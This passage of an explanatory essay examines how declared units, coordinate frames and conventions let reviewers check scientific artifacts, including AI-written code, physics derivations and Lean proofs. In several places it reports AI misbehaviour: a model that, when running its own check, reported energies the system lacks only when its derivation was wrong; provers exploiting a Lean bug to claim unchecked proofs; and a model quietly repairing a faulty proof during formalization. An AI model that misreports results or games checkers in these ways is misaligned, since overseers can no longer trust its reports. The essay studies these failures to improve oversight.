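CamFort asks the programmer. It is a tool for Fortran, the language of many weather and climate models, and it reads units from comments, so adding them does not affect the program. Danish, Orchard and Rice (2024), in *Incremental units-of-measure verification*, illustrate it with the formula for a moving object,

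x = ½at² + v₀t + x₀.

The program adds the three terms on the right and stores the sum in x, so all four must have the same unit. CamFort turns these requirements into equations between units and solves them. The programmer declares a in m/s², v₀ in m/s and x in metres. Since v₀t must be in metres, t must be in seconds, and x₀ must also be in metres. If the programmer also declared t in metres, v₀t would be in m²/s, and CamFort would report a conflict.

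Declaring units in a large program still takes a lot of work. *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification* (Orchard, Contrastin and colleagues, 2020) reports about one variable for every ten lines of scientific Fortran. At that rate, a model with over a million lines, such as the UK Met Office's, would need roughly 100,000 declarations. In a collection of small programs, inferring units automatically reduced the number of declarations by about 80%. If the same reduction held for a large model, around 20,000 would remain. CamFort lists a minimal set of variables to declare, but somebody still has to find each variable's unit, often from incomplete documentation.

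Danish and colleagues tried CamFort on three parts of the Weather Research and Forecasting Model, which has over half a million lines. In the first, they added 18 declarations across 82 lines and found code that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, which makes the result a trillion times too small. A person probably noticed this mistake while adding units, because labels alone do not show whether a conversion factor has the right value. The second part, with 25 declarations in 127 lines, had a contradiction in its wind speeds. In the third, CamFort flagged an equation that mixed kelvins and degrees Celsius, but both were changes in temperature, so the result was correct. Three parts of one model are too few to estimate how common such errors are, but they suggest that having to write down units can reveal a mistake before any checker runs.

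PhysFrame (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) checks robot software without needing declarations from the programmer. It works on projects that use ROS, a widely used framework in which a simple commercial robot can have up to 81 frames. It infers each variable's frame from the code and from ROS conventions, such as the rule that the axes of a robot's body should point forward, left and up, in that order. It then applies rules like those of wave_geometry. Two quantities in one operation must share a frame, and a conversion must start from the frame of its input.

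One of the errors PhysFrame caught was in code that connected ROS to a mapping program with different axes. The code converted forward-left-up axes into right-down-forward ones, did its calculation and never converted the result back. PhysFrame followed the three fixed rotations through the code, found that the result was in right-down-forward axes, and reported a conflict with the fixed ROS convention of forward-left-up axes, which it used in place of a declaration.

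Across 180 projects, PhysFrame reported 190 inconsistencies, and Kate and colleagues judged 154 of them (81%) to be real. Most of the 154 were missing frame labels (100) or misleading names (29), not conflicts between two frames. Only 8 of the 17 reports of incorrect conversions, the category closest to the wind example, were real. There is therefore much stronger evidence that this kind of checker finds missing declarations than that it finds wrong frames. The team sent 52 reports to developers and received 18 replies. Developers had fixed or acknowledged the problem in 15 cases and declined to act in three, for example because they did not expect anyone else to use the code.

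SA4U covers both units and frames, which it takes from two sources. The first is the published list of messages that drones exchange with ground stations, which gives the unit of each field. The second is a simulated flight, from which SA4U infers that a variable is an altitude in metres if it always stays close to the drone's simulated altitude in metres. Units are easy to mix up because the message list itself gives distances in metres in more than 450 fields and in centimetres in 35.

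Taylor and colleagues ran SA4U on ArduPilot and on PX4, another popular drone program, and found 14 new bugs, at least 12 of which involved a frame. Phys, an earlier checker that handles only dimensions, found none of the 14, even after the team gave it the units from the message list. This agrees with the table above, in which a dimension exposes only the first kind of error. SA4U also found five of six known bugs and missed the sixth because it misclassified an ordinary multiplication as a conversion between frames.

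One of the new bugs was in how ArduPilot handled messages about obstacles. Each message has a field that names its frame, but the code ignored that field and treated every angle as relative to the drone. The fix was to reject messages in any other frame.

Tools that infer units and frames can raise false alarms. In five randomly chosen files, SA4U gave 32 reports, including duplicates, and 12 of them were wrong. Kate and colleagues say that PhysFrame can both miss errors and flag correct code, and they expect that frameworks in which developers declare frames explicitly would allow a checker without these faults. Some newer software builds frames in from the start. In *CORSIKA 8* (2026), which simulates particle showers, every point and vector belongs to a specific coordinate system, and each new system has a stated conversion from an existing one.

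An AI model could do much of the declaring, since it can label every variable as it writes the code. This would remove the burden that Orchard and colleagues describe, but the labels could still be wrong.

### Checking what AI models write

Much AI output is prose, so a checker has to find the quantities before it can compare them. Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, tested this kind of checking on 1,500 pairs of sentences. Each pair combines a sentence based on a scientific paper with a summary that may get a number or unit wrong, such as by changing 12 nM, a molar concentration, to 12 mg/mL, a mass concentration. Because the checker compares the summary with the original sentence, it can also catch wrong values, which comparing units alone would miss.

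Zhang's UnitGraph verifier is a program with fixed rules and no AI model. It works in four stages:

1. It extracts the quantities and units from both sentences.
2. It compares their dimensions and sizes.
3. It looks for reversed comparisons, such as "higher" in place of "lower".
4. It looks for claims that the original does not support, such as "the highest ever reported".

Its F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, averaged 0.537 out of 1 across the five possible verdicts. The best ready-made neural fact-checker scored 0.295, and none of the ready-made checkers detected any errors of scale. A small neural model that Zhang trained for the task scored 0.899, and Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the large general models, scored 0.973.

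The UnitGraph verifier's rules also did poorly when a summary expressed the same quantity in another unit, such as 368.15 K for 95 °C, accepting only 48.1% of these rewrites. The conversion is simple arithmetic, so the difficulty is probably in reading quantities out of prose, which a declaration in a fixed format would avoid. The small neural model accepted only 36.5%, but this rose to 98.2% after Zhang trained it on more examples of equivalent quantities.

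The verifier counts a difference in size as an error of scale only if it is at least tenfold. Reading feet as metres, as in the flood plan, changes a height by a factor of about 3.3, so it would not count.

Programs can also check a model's reasoning while the model is working. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, gave three models 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics. While a model wrote its solution, a program extracted each equation and tested it by substituting numbers. If the two sides differed, the program deleted whatever came after the faulty step, added a note about the mismatch and let the model continue. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points. The program found a faulty equation in 22% to 72% of the answers that were wrong without this help, depending on the model.

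The program tests each equation without reference to the problem, so it misses a mistaken premise when the calculation that follows is correct. It can also reject a correct step. If a problem states that x is positive, √(x²) = x is true, but the program rejects it after substituting −2. Angle units cause the same trouble. In degrees, sin(90) = 1 is correct, but a checker that assumes radians gets 0.894. Declaring degrees in a form the checker can read would prevent the false alarm. Elimelech and colleagues similarly suggest that future models could state their assumptions so that a checker can use them.

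A check also helps more when there are more errors to find. In *AI Buckingham* (2026), checking dimensions and allowing one revision raised the success rate by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini but by only 2.0 for GPT-5 mini.

### A rough formula for the share caught

For errors that a declaration can expose, the share that a check catches depends roughly on three things:

share caught = (1 − c) × p × s,

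where c is the chance that the declaration repeats the error, p is the chance that the check runs, and s is its sensitivity, meaning the share of the remaining errors that it flags. The formula is illustrative. It treats the three as independent, which they may not be, since a confusing task could raise c and lower s together.

Suppose 200 artifacts contain an error in their frame, and take these invented values. The declaration repeats the error with probability c = 0.25, the check is run with probability p = 0.8, and a check that is run catches an error the declaration doesn't repeat with probability s = 0.9. The share caught is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.54, or 108 artifacts. With the other values unchanged, a perfect checker (s = 1) would raise the number caught to 120, halving c would raise it to 126, and running the check every time (p = 1) would raise it to 135.

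Sensitivity can be very high when the checker has a correct reference, as in Song and colleagues' tests on altered simulation inputs, but it is zero for the errors in the last three rows of the error table. The chance that the check runs depends partly on the resources it needs and partly on false alarms. If three in eight reports are wrong, as in SA4U's sample, people may stop running the checker.

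The chance that the declaration repeats the error is the least certain of the three. It would not be zero even if people wrote the declarations, since McKeever cites an experiment in which people chose the right unit only 51% of the time. For AI models, Song and colleagues tested the effect of faulty specifications by taking those that three models had written for their own simulations and correcting a third of the errors, then two thirds, then all that they could. At each stage the models repaired their code, either by checking it themselves or with a report from the checker. With the original specifications, code repaired from the checker's report scored 0.018 to 0.048 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than code the models had checked themselves. Each round of corrections improved the checker's results relative to self-checking, and after the last round code repaired from its report scored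 0.012 to 0.047 higher.

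## Conventions and baselines in scientific results

An engineer can check a physical datum, such as the edge of a plate or a mark beside a tide gauge, by looking at it. In theoretical physics, much of the reference frame consists of conventions, arbitrary choices of sign or scale that people must share before they can compare results. Other sciences often report changes from a baseline. The first premise, that an outsider cannot define an artifact's errors without its frame, applies to both conventions and baselines. The one large exception is results that are the same under every convention.

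### One mass, two signs

Physicists often work in units where the speed of light is 1. The mass m of a particle with energy E and momentum q then follows from E² − q² = m². Relativity treats energy and momentum as parts of a single quantity, p. Its square depends on the metric signature, a convention about which parts count as positive:

- With the signature (+, −, −, −), p² = E² − q² = m².
- With the signature (−, +, +, +), p² = −E² + q² = −m².

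A particle with E = 5 and q = 3 has a mass of 4, so p² is 16 under the signature (+, −, −, −) and −16 under (−, +, +, +). If an AI model writes p² = −16 without naming its signature, it could be describing this particle under (−, +, +, +). No ordinary particle has this value under (+, −, −, −), but the momentum that two particles exchange when they scatter can. A reviewer who doesn't know the signature and which momentum is meant therefore cannot tell whether the equation is correct or has a sign error.

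Mixing signatures can do more damage than flipping a sign. Many calculations in particle physics use a propagator, a formula for how a disturbance in a field travels between two points. For the simplest kind of field it is

i / (p² − m²) with (+, −, −, −), and
−i / (p² + m²) with (−, +, +, +).

If m = 4, E = 6 and q = 3, the first formula gives i / (27 − 16) = i/11, and the second gives −i / (−27 + 16), which is also i/11. (In the middle of a collision, E² − q² need not equal m².) If a model combines the first formula from one textbook with p² = −27 from another, it gets i / (−27 − 16) = −i/43. This result has the wrong sign and is about a quarter of the correct size, but its units are correct.

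A complete declaration can be long. QFT-Bench, a set of 75 problems in quantum field theory by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, includes one about the propagator of a massive vector field. The problem states the signature, the sign in the exponent of the Fourier transform and the place of a factor of (2π)⁴. It also tells the solver to set a small quantity, ε, to zero at the end. The reference answer is

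−i / (p² + m²) × (η + pp/m²),

where η is the metric and pp stands for products of the components of p. Under the other signature, the same propagator is −i / (p² − m²) × (η − pp/m²). Both are correct, but a program that compared them without converting would report an error.

The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, needs its own convention. Transforming a signal and converting it back requires a total factor of 1/(2π) for each dimension. Some authors put the whole factor in the return step, while others put 1/√(2π) in each direction. Their transforms of the same signal differ by a factor of √(2π), or about 2.5, in one dimension and (2π)², or about 39, in four. A checker can detect mixed conventions by transforming a one-dimensional signal and converting it back, because the result will be about 2.5 times too large or too small. The test passes if the author used either convention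 throughout, so a second team still needs to know which one it was before comparing the transforms themselves.

Setting the speed of light to 1 also weakens automated unit checks. Mass and energy then have the same unit, so a checker cannot detect a missing factor of c². Someone who puts an electron's mass, 9.11 × 10⁻³¹ kg, into E = m and reads the answer in joules gets an energy that is too small by a factor of 9 × 10¹⁶. In *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) list mixing ordinary and natural units among the weaknesses of language models. They also write that when a problem is ambiguous, a human scientist typically asks for clarification, whereas models tend to pick one reading at random without justifying it. Their position paper does not measure how often either happens.

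Masses, lifetimes and collision probabilities do not depend on the metric signature or on where the factors of 2π are placed, so a reviewer needs to know only the unit to compare a predicted lifetime with a measured one. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) used this in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* when they designed problems for training AI models. The answer to some of these problems is a ratio of two related quantities, so any shared normalisation cancels. Where a client can ask for a quantity that does not depend on conventions, doing so may be a better safeguard than a declaration of conventions, because the model has one less thing to get wrong.

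### Three norms for reporting results

Geneticists, climate scientists and medical laboratories have each made part of the frame compulsory, and their rules support different checks.

The HGVS nomenclature, the international standard for naming variants in genes, requires authors to cite a reference sequence and its version. The variant that causes sickle-cell disease is written NM_000518.5:c.20A>T. The first part identifies version 5 of a reference sequence for a haemoglobin gene, "c." means that the count starts at the beginning of the protein-coding part, and "20A>T" means that letter 20 changes from A to T. Because the name includes the original letter, a second team can check it against the cited version. If letter 20 there is not an A, the position, the letter or the reference is wrong.

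The test can miss an error, however. In the protein, the same variant is Glu7Val, meaning that the amino acid valine replaces glutamate at position 7. Older papers call it Glu6Val because they do not count the first amino acid, which the cell removes. A reader who looks up Glu6Val in the modern numbering finds proline at position 6 and notices the mismatch. But the protein has two glutamates in a row, so a reader who looks up Glu7Val in the old numbering finds the wrong glutamate at position 7, and the name still passes the test.

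Climate scientists report temperature anomalies, which are differences from the average over a base period:

anomaly = temperature − average over the base period.

The Copernicus Climate Change Service, the European Union's climate monitor, put 2024 at 0.72 °C above the 1991–2020 average and 1.60 °C above the 1850–1900 average. The figures differ because the later period was itself 0.88 °C warmer than the earlier one. A reader who took 0.72 °C as warming since the nineteenth century would conclude that the world was less than halfway to 1.5 °C, when the year had passed that level.

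When a paper names its base period, a second team can average its own record over the same years and compare results. Changing the base period shifts every year by the same amount, so 2024 was 0.12 °C warmer than 2023 whichever period is used. Readers can therefore check rankings and trends without knowing the base period, but they need it to check statements about a threshold. The choice of period also affects how closely two teams should agree. Thermometers covered little of the globe in 1850–1900, so estimates of the average temperature for those years vary more than estimates for 1991–2020.

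Units need a form that programs can read. The Unified Code for Units of Measure, which many medical record systems use, gives each unit an exact code. The international foot is [ft_i] and the US survey foot is [ft_us], so a program can distinguish them. The code also marks some units, such as the international unit, as impossible to convert without more information. The international unit measures a substance by its biological effect, so 400 international units are 10 micrograms of vitamin D but 120 micrograms of vitamin A. A program that reads the code can require the substance before converting a dose.

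Even with an exact unit, 0.72 °C could be a thermometer reading (273.87 K) or an anomaly (0.72 K). The CF Conventions now have a label that distinguishes the two.

### Baselines for AI test scores

Machine-learning papers usually compare a new score with a baseline, such as the score of an older model or of the same model before extra training. The size of an improvement is ambiguous if the authors do not say whether it is absolute or relative, because an error rate that falls from 10% to 8% has fallen by two percentage points or by 20%. Naming the baseline model helps, but its score also depends on the number of attempts it had and the grading method.

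Woodward and colleagues report two scores. The first, mean@k, is the average share of correct answers over k attempts at each problem. The second, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k attempts is right. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem, its mean@5 is 30% and its pass@5 is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

Comparing a new model's pass@5 with an old model's mean@5 could show a gain of 53 points even if the two models were equally good. The names do not fully prevent this, since other papers commonly call mean@k "pass@1", as Woodward and colleagues point out. Their own baseline is specific enough for another team to rerun. They name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the starting model and limit its answers to 32,768 tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, then raised the starting model's mean@5 by 5.6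 to 5.9 points on three sets of problems.

The grading method can affect a score as much as the model does. Liu and colleagues first used an algebra program to check whether each answer matched the reference. When the program could not confirm a match, an AI judge, Claude Opus 5, decided. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 68.0% from the algebra program alone and 100% after the judge's review, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 85.3% and 98.7%. Gemini therefore leads by 17.3 points on the first measure and trails by 1.3 points on the second. In a sense neither ranking is wrong, but a reader who is not told how the answers were graded cannot judge between them.

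### Convention errors in AI physics

In *Bethe Ansatz with a Large Language Model*, Pozsgay and Vona (2026) describe convention errors in research. They had ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and 5.4 Pro solve three spin chains (rows of tiny quantum magnets) that had no published solutions. The method, the Bethe ansatz, starts from a guess about the form of the quantum state. The guess leads to equations for the momenta of the particles in the chain, and the momenta give the energies.

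The model solved all three chains but made mistakes on the way, which it corrected once the researchers pointed them out. The mistakes included an extra minus sign, two momenta in the wrong order, and a matrix used in place of a closely related one. Pozsgay and Vona remark that a human could easily make the same mistakes before settling all the conventions.

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows why the order of two momenta matters. Suppose a particle travels around a ring of L = 10 sites and its wave shifts by an angle θ = 0.5 when it passes another particle. For the wave to join up with itself, its momentum p has to satisfy

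10p = 2π + θ, so p ≈ 0.678.

Swapping the two particles in the formula reverses the sign of θ and gives p ≈ 0.578. If the energy is 1 − cos p, the energy falls from 0.221 to 0.163. Both values look reasonable, and no problem is visible in the algebra.

To find such errors, Pozsgay and Vona compared the energies from the equations with those from exact diagonalization, which calculates them directly from the definition of the chain, without the ansatz. This calculation is practical only for short chains, but wrong equations almost always give wrong energies, so a few comparisons are usually enough. One mismatch exposed a more serious mistake than a wrong sign, because the model had worked out equations for two particles and extended them to any number without checking that this was valid. Once given the numerical data, it switched to a more complicated version of the method.

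The overseer in this case did not need to know the model's conventions, because the energies are the same under all of them. However, the comparison had to be independent of the model. When the model ran it, it sometimes reported energies that the chain does not have. This happened only in runs where the derivation was already wrong and reporting the true energies would have revealed the error, so the researchers moved the diagonalization to a separate program. Comparing energies also missed some intermediate formulas that were wrong even though the final ones were right. Anyone who reused such a formula would need to know its conventions to find the error.

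Woodward and colleagues had to specify conventions because a program grades the answers to their problems. The model being tested writes its answer as a short Python function, and the grader usually runs it on five sets of inputs and checks that the results match a reference to within 0.000001. A correct answer could fail if it used the other metric signature, so the AI model that wrote each problem also wrote a minimal list of conventions to go with it.

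In a few problems, this list gave away too much of the solution. For example, a hypothetical problem might ask which particle states contribute to a process, while its conventions include the instruction to "sum over the two transverse states". Woodward and colleagues noticed the leaks only after they had trained a model on the problems. When they corrected the problems, the model's score fell from about 60 to about 54. A later model that scored 57 on the corrected problems would be better, but would look worse next to the old score of 60, so the version of the test is part of the baseline too. For future datasets, they would write one global list of conventions and give it to every model, much as GeoJSON fixes one coordinate system for every file.

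The leak is evidence against having an examiner write separate conventions for each problem. It is weaker evidence against asking the solver to declare its own conventions, since a solver cannot leak the answer to itself. A global list of conventions has an advantage over both approaches because nobody can adjust it to suit a particular result.

Liu and colleagues tried their questions on Claude Sonnet 5, read its answers by hand, and found that some of the questions had missing assumptions, undefined notation or unspecified conventions. One problem had no single correct answer until it specified the direction of a path and the order of two quantities in a list. Even specialists may not notice that they have left out part of the reference frame until somebody answers in a different one.

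Once the questions were complete, twelve of the 39 models scored above 95%. Some of the remaining mistakes were what Liu and colleagues call strong-prior errors, in which a model gives a familiar textbook formula or convention although the problem specifies another. Kimi K3, for instance, had to calculate a conserved charge from a transformation that fixed its scale. It correctly derived

Q/e + θeg/8π²,

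where Q and g are the electric and magnetic parts, e is the strength of the force and θ is a constant. It then multiplied everything by e, so that the electric part would have its usual textbook size. A unit check would accept either version because e has no dimension here.

The client had declared the frame, but Kimi K3 used a different one. It did state that it was switching to the conventional normalisation, so a reader who compared that statement with the problem would see the conflict and could divide by e to recover the right answer. Without the statement, the reader would have had only a formula that was wrong by an unexplained factor. The grading rules still count the answer as wrong, which seems fair, since a program using the formula would not read the explanation.

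### How common these errors are

*CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that unit and notation errors are rare. It tested 18 models on 520 problems about the physics of solids and liquids, and GPT-4o sorted the mistakes of 17 of them into eight types. Each of the 17 made between 0 and 6 unit errors and between 0 and 11 notation errors, compared with 123 to 325 conceptual errors. Across all 17 models, units and notation account for about 2% of the errors.

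The true share of frame errors is probably higher. GPT-4o's instructions listed sign errors under mathematical mistakes, which make up about a quarter of the total, and normalisation errors can end up there too. In one problem, a particle decays into two identical particles, and its lifetime is 8π times an expression in the masses and the coupling μ. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 both answered 32π times the same expression, which would be correct if the interaction strength were written as μ/2, a common convention, instead of μ as in the problem. GPT-4o classified both answers as mathematical errors. The benchmark also leaves fewer chances for frame errors than ordinary work does, because reviewers removed ambiguous questions and the scoring program converts units before comparing numbers.

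QFT-Bench provides an October 2026 count of errors, which an AI judge again sorted by kind. The table gives each kind as a share of the wrong answers in each group of models.

| Kind of error | Higher-scoring half | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 23.4% | 47.2% |
| Calculation | 21.6% | 18.6% |
| Strong-prior | 23.4% | 13.4% |
| Not following instructions | 31.5% | 20.8% |

Better models fall back on textbook conventions less often, although these strong-prior errors make up a larger share of their mistakes. The higher-scoring half of the models got only about 5% of their answers wrong, and the others about a third, so strong-prior errors affected roughly 1% of all answers from the better models and 4% from the rest. Conceptual errors dropped even more, so a reviewer who finds a mistake by a strong model has more reason to suspect the convention than with a weaker model.

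These percentages are only a rough guide to convention errors. The strong-prior group includes cases where a model recalled a formula that did not apply under any convention. It also leaves out some normalisation errors. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra read a particle's mass from an equation as if one term had the usual factor of ½, which Liu and colleagues count as a calculation error. Three human experts agreed with the judge on whether an answer was right in 98% of a sample of 60, but Liu and colleagues report no such comparison for how the judge classified errors. Every problem states its conventions, so the percentages measure how often models depart from a declared frame. The error rate is likely to be higher when no frame is declared.

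Sign errors also occur in AI-written mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that all failed because of the same sign error. According to Retraction Watch, it invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. "Sign error" could mean that the model dropped a minus sign in the algebra or that it combined two formulas with opposite conventions. A declared convention could help a checker find the second kind of mistake but would do little about the first, so the withdrawals are not evidence that declarations would have helped. A proof checker could catch either mistake inside a proof, but it would accept a definition with the wrong sign if everything that followed was consistent with it.

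## Whether the declaration matches the artifact

An overseer who compares an artifact with its declared frame relies on the third premise, that the declaration is true of the artifact and does not repeat the artifact's mistake. NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter is the best-known case of a false declaration. Engineers had specified the right unit in an official document, but for months nobody checked whether the data used it.

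### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the orbiter in December 1998 to study the weather on Mars. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver, while a team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it. The orbiter controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, flywheels that turn the craft one way by spinning the other way. Its solar array was lopsided, so sunlight pressed unevenly on the craft. This made the wheels build up momentum, which small thrusters had to fire to remove. Each firing also pushed the craft slightly off course. To allow for this, the navigators needed the impulse of each firing, which is its force multiplied by its duration.

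NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the error to a program on the ground. After each firing, this program calculated the impulse and wrote it to a file, which JPL's navigation software used to update the craft's path. The file's interface specification required newton-seconds (N·s), but the program wrote pound-force-seconds (lbf·s). One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software understated the effect of every firing by that factor.

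Suppose a firing delivers 1 lbf·s (an invented figure). The orbiter had a mass of 629 kg at launch, so its velocity changes by

4.45 / 629 ≈ 0.0071 m/s.

The navigation software reads 1 N·s and calculates 1 / 629 ≈ 0.0016 m/s. The difference of 0.0055 m/s adds up to about 14 km in 30 days if nothing else acts on the craft. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected.

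A dimension check would have passed, because both units are a force multiplied by a time. A unit check could have caught the error only if it used the unit the program actually wrote. The declaration was in a separate document, and a checker that took the unit from there would have mislabelled the numbers as N·s, as everyone else did.

The file also broke the same specification's format rules, and those faults were obvious. For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the files and relied on emails telling them when a firing was happening. They began using the corrected files in April 1999, and within a week they saw signs that the data understated the firings.

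The cause was difficult to find from Earth. The navigators could measure the craft's speed directly only along the line of sight, using the Doppler shift of its radio signal, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. They also did not know until long after launch that the orbiter calculated its own velocity changes and sent them to Earth. The onboard program used metric units and was correct. The investigators thought an early comparison of its figures with the tracking data might have exposed the error.

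There was another warning. The navigators calculated the path from Doppler and distance measurements together and from each alone, and the Doppler-only path consistently passed closer to Mars. They discussed their concerns by email instead of using the project's formal system for reporting problems, and nobody resolved the disagreement. The estimates of the first closest approach then fell:

| Estimate | Height above Mars |
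|---|---|
| Planned for the course correction of 15 September | 226 km |
| During the following week | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before the engine fired to enter orbit | As low as 110 km |
| After the loss, with corrected thruster data | 57 km |

The orbiter could survive down to about 80 km. Even the last estimate before arrival was above that limit, and the team had not prepared the emergency manoeuvre that might have raised the path. The signal disappeared on 23 September. Six days later, after the navigators had consulted the spacecraft engineers, the teams found the unit error.

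According to NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), neither the programmers nor the testers had used the specification properly, and the investigators found no evidence of a complete end-to-end test. Because the specification defined what the file should contain, a tester could in principle have detected the error, but only by knowing the impulse of at least one firing. Without that, the number in the file would have looked plausible even when read beside the specification.

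### Claim, artifact and verdict

Automated checks of AI work can miss the same kind of mismatch. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, separate three things in any check of AI-produced research. The claim is what the author states. The artifact is what the tool runs, such as a script, a simulation or a formal theorem. The verdict is what the tool reports, such as "converged" or "proof accepted". A good tool gives a reliable verdict on the artifact, but it cannot check whether the artifact expresses the claim. In the orbiter's case, a program could have correctly found the corrected file's format valid even though the claim that the file held newton-seconds was false.

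Proof assistants make the distinction especially clear because their verdicts are so reliable. Lean, the most widely used one for AI-written mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step follows. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a faulty proof. The theorem is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The faulty proof factors the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but the left side is 1. The correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When the model was asked to put the written argument into Lean, it used the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted the proof. Lean was right to accept it, but anyone who took this as a check of the written proof would have been misled.

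A Lean formalization can change a proof's statements as well as its argument. In OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, one step bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean statement uses m + 5, a weaker result because it requires more information about the input. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the Lean code does not verify the bound printed in the paper, though they do not dispute the main theorem, which Lean has checked.

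A small difference can matter more when it is in the main theorem. Erdős Problem 124 concerns whether every whole number beyond some point is a sum of distinct powers of certain whole numbers, called bases. Each base d must be at least 3, and the values of 1/(d − 1) must add up to at least 1. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in its library of formal conjectures, now lists one version in which each base can contribute its zeroth power, which is 1, and another in which the powers start higher.

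The bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 show the difference. They meet the condition, since their fractions add up to about 1.05. If ones are allowed, 10 can be written as 9 + 1. If the exponents start at one, every power is a multiple of 3, so no sum can equal 10 or any other number that is not a multiple of 3. The second version therefore needs a further restriction on the bases to be true.

Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, proved the version with ones. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes this version as weaker than what Erdős intended and reports that nobody noticed the discrepancy until the AI found a trivial proof. Nguyễn reported the proof on a Lean forum in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct.

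Lean also has conventions that a mathematician may not expect. In the natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. A formula can therefore look right but mean something else in Lean, much as a height is misread when the reader assumes the wrong datum. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks for such traps and other defects on about 10,000 formal problems, including several copies of the same collections. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases a machine-checkable argument showed that the statement was impossible to prove or empty. *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean projects, accordingly scores a completed proof separately from the faithfulness of its statement.

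### Three ways a declaration fails

A declaration may be boilerplate. If a model puts "all lengths in metres" at the top of every file, whatever units the file uses, the sentence gives no information about that file. The Mars Climate Orbiter's specification had the same weakness once people treated it as a description of the data, because it would have named newton-seconds whatever units the program wrote.

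A declaration may also share a mistake with the artifact, as when a model treats the pumping-station bolt as sea level in both. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) studies a closely related problem, in which a document gives a familiar word a special meaning. In one distribution contract, "Trademarks" means only the names in an exhibit. GPT-5.6 Terra was asked whether the distributor had to report misuse of a similar name that was not in the exhibit, and it answered correctly only when it was given the definition.

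Wu and Xiao then tested whether a model could supply the missing definition itself. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 761 multiple-choice questions about made-up trading and restaurant vocabularies:

| Definition given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| The model's own, from general knowledge | 71% |
| The source's | 97% |

Using the model's own definitions corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 right ones wrong. Asking the model again did not help much more. Of the 229 questions it first got wrong, it gave the same wrong answer to 93 in all ten further attempts, and a majority vote still got 142 wrong. The model's stated confidence was also of little use for identifying wrong answers.

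These questions are about the meanings of words, and AI models drafted most of them, so the percentages do not apply to units and datums. The comparison is still relevant to declarations, because a model gains no new information by writing down its own assumption. A client could instead require the model to quote the passage that specifies the datum, or to report that it found none. The overseer would then learn of a missing passage before any calculation.

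A model may miss its own mistake even if it reviews its work repeatedly. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize statistical learning theory in Lean, three false statements passed several rounds of the AI's own review. The AI kept failing to prove them and proposed larger and larger rewrites of the proofs, until a person constructed counterexamples to the statements.

Finally, a declaration may be deliberately false. It is hard to establish that an AI model intended to mislead, even when it admits a flaw and still reports the task as solved, or calls an unfinished solid model complete. But training can reward false reports. An older version of Lean had a bug that let one command report success without a properly checked proof, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues list three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on it. They warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will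 exploit any such loophole that raises their reward.

Whether a false declaration adapts to the check matters more to an overseer than whether it was intentional. Boilerplate is the same in every file, so it will eventually contradict one of them. But a model that can predict which label a checker expects can supply that label every time, even when it is false.

### Remedies and the failures they catch

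| Remedy | Copied boilerplate | Shared mistake | Deliberate misstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach the unit to each value | Yes, if the calculation produces the unit | No | No |
| Read the frame out of the artifact | Usually | Rarely | If the artifact contains the evidence |
| Test a control point | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model cannot see the answer |
| Convert to a second frame and back | If a separate program converts back | Only a mistake in the conversion | Only one about the conversion |
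| Obtain a second derivation | Yes | If the second author reads the source differently | Yes |

**Attaching the unit to each value** keeps the declaration with the data. The orbiter's ground program would have written "1.00 lbf·s" instead of "1.00", and the navigation software could have converted this to 4.45 N·s or rejected the file. For this to work, the program has to carry the units of force and time through each step of the calculation and print the unit that results. If the programmer just has it print "N·s" after every number, the file repeats the same false declaration on every line.

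**Reading the frame out of the artifact** means working out the frame without looking at the declaration, then comparing the two. A program can do this for a map file from the size of the coordinates, as with Swiss eastings in the millions. An auditor could have done it for the orbiter by tracing the thruster's force in the ground program back to the manufacturer's figure, which was in pounds.

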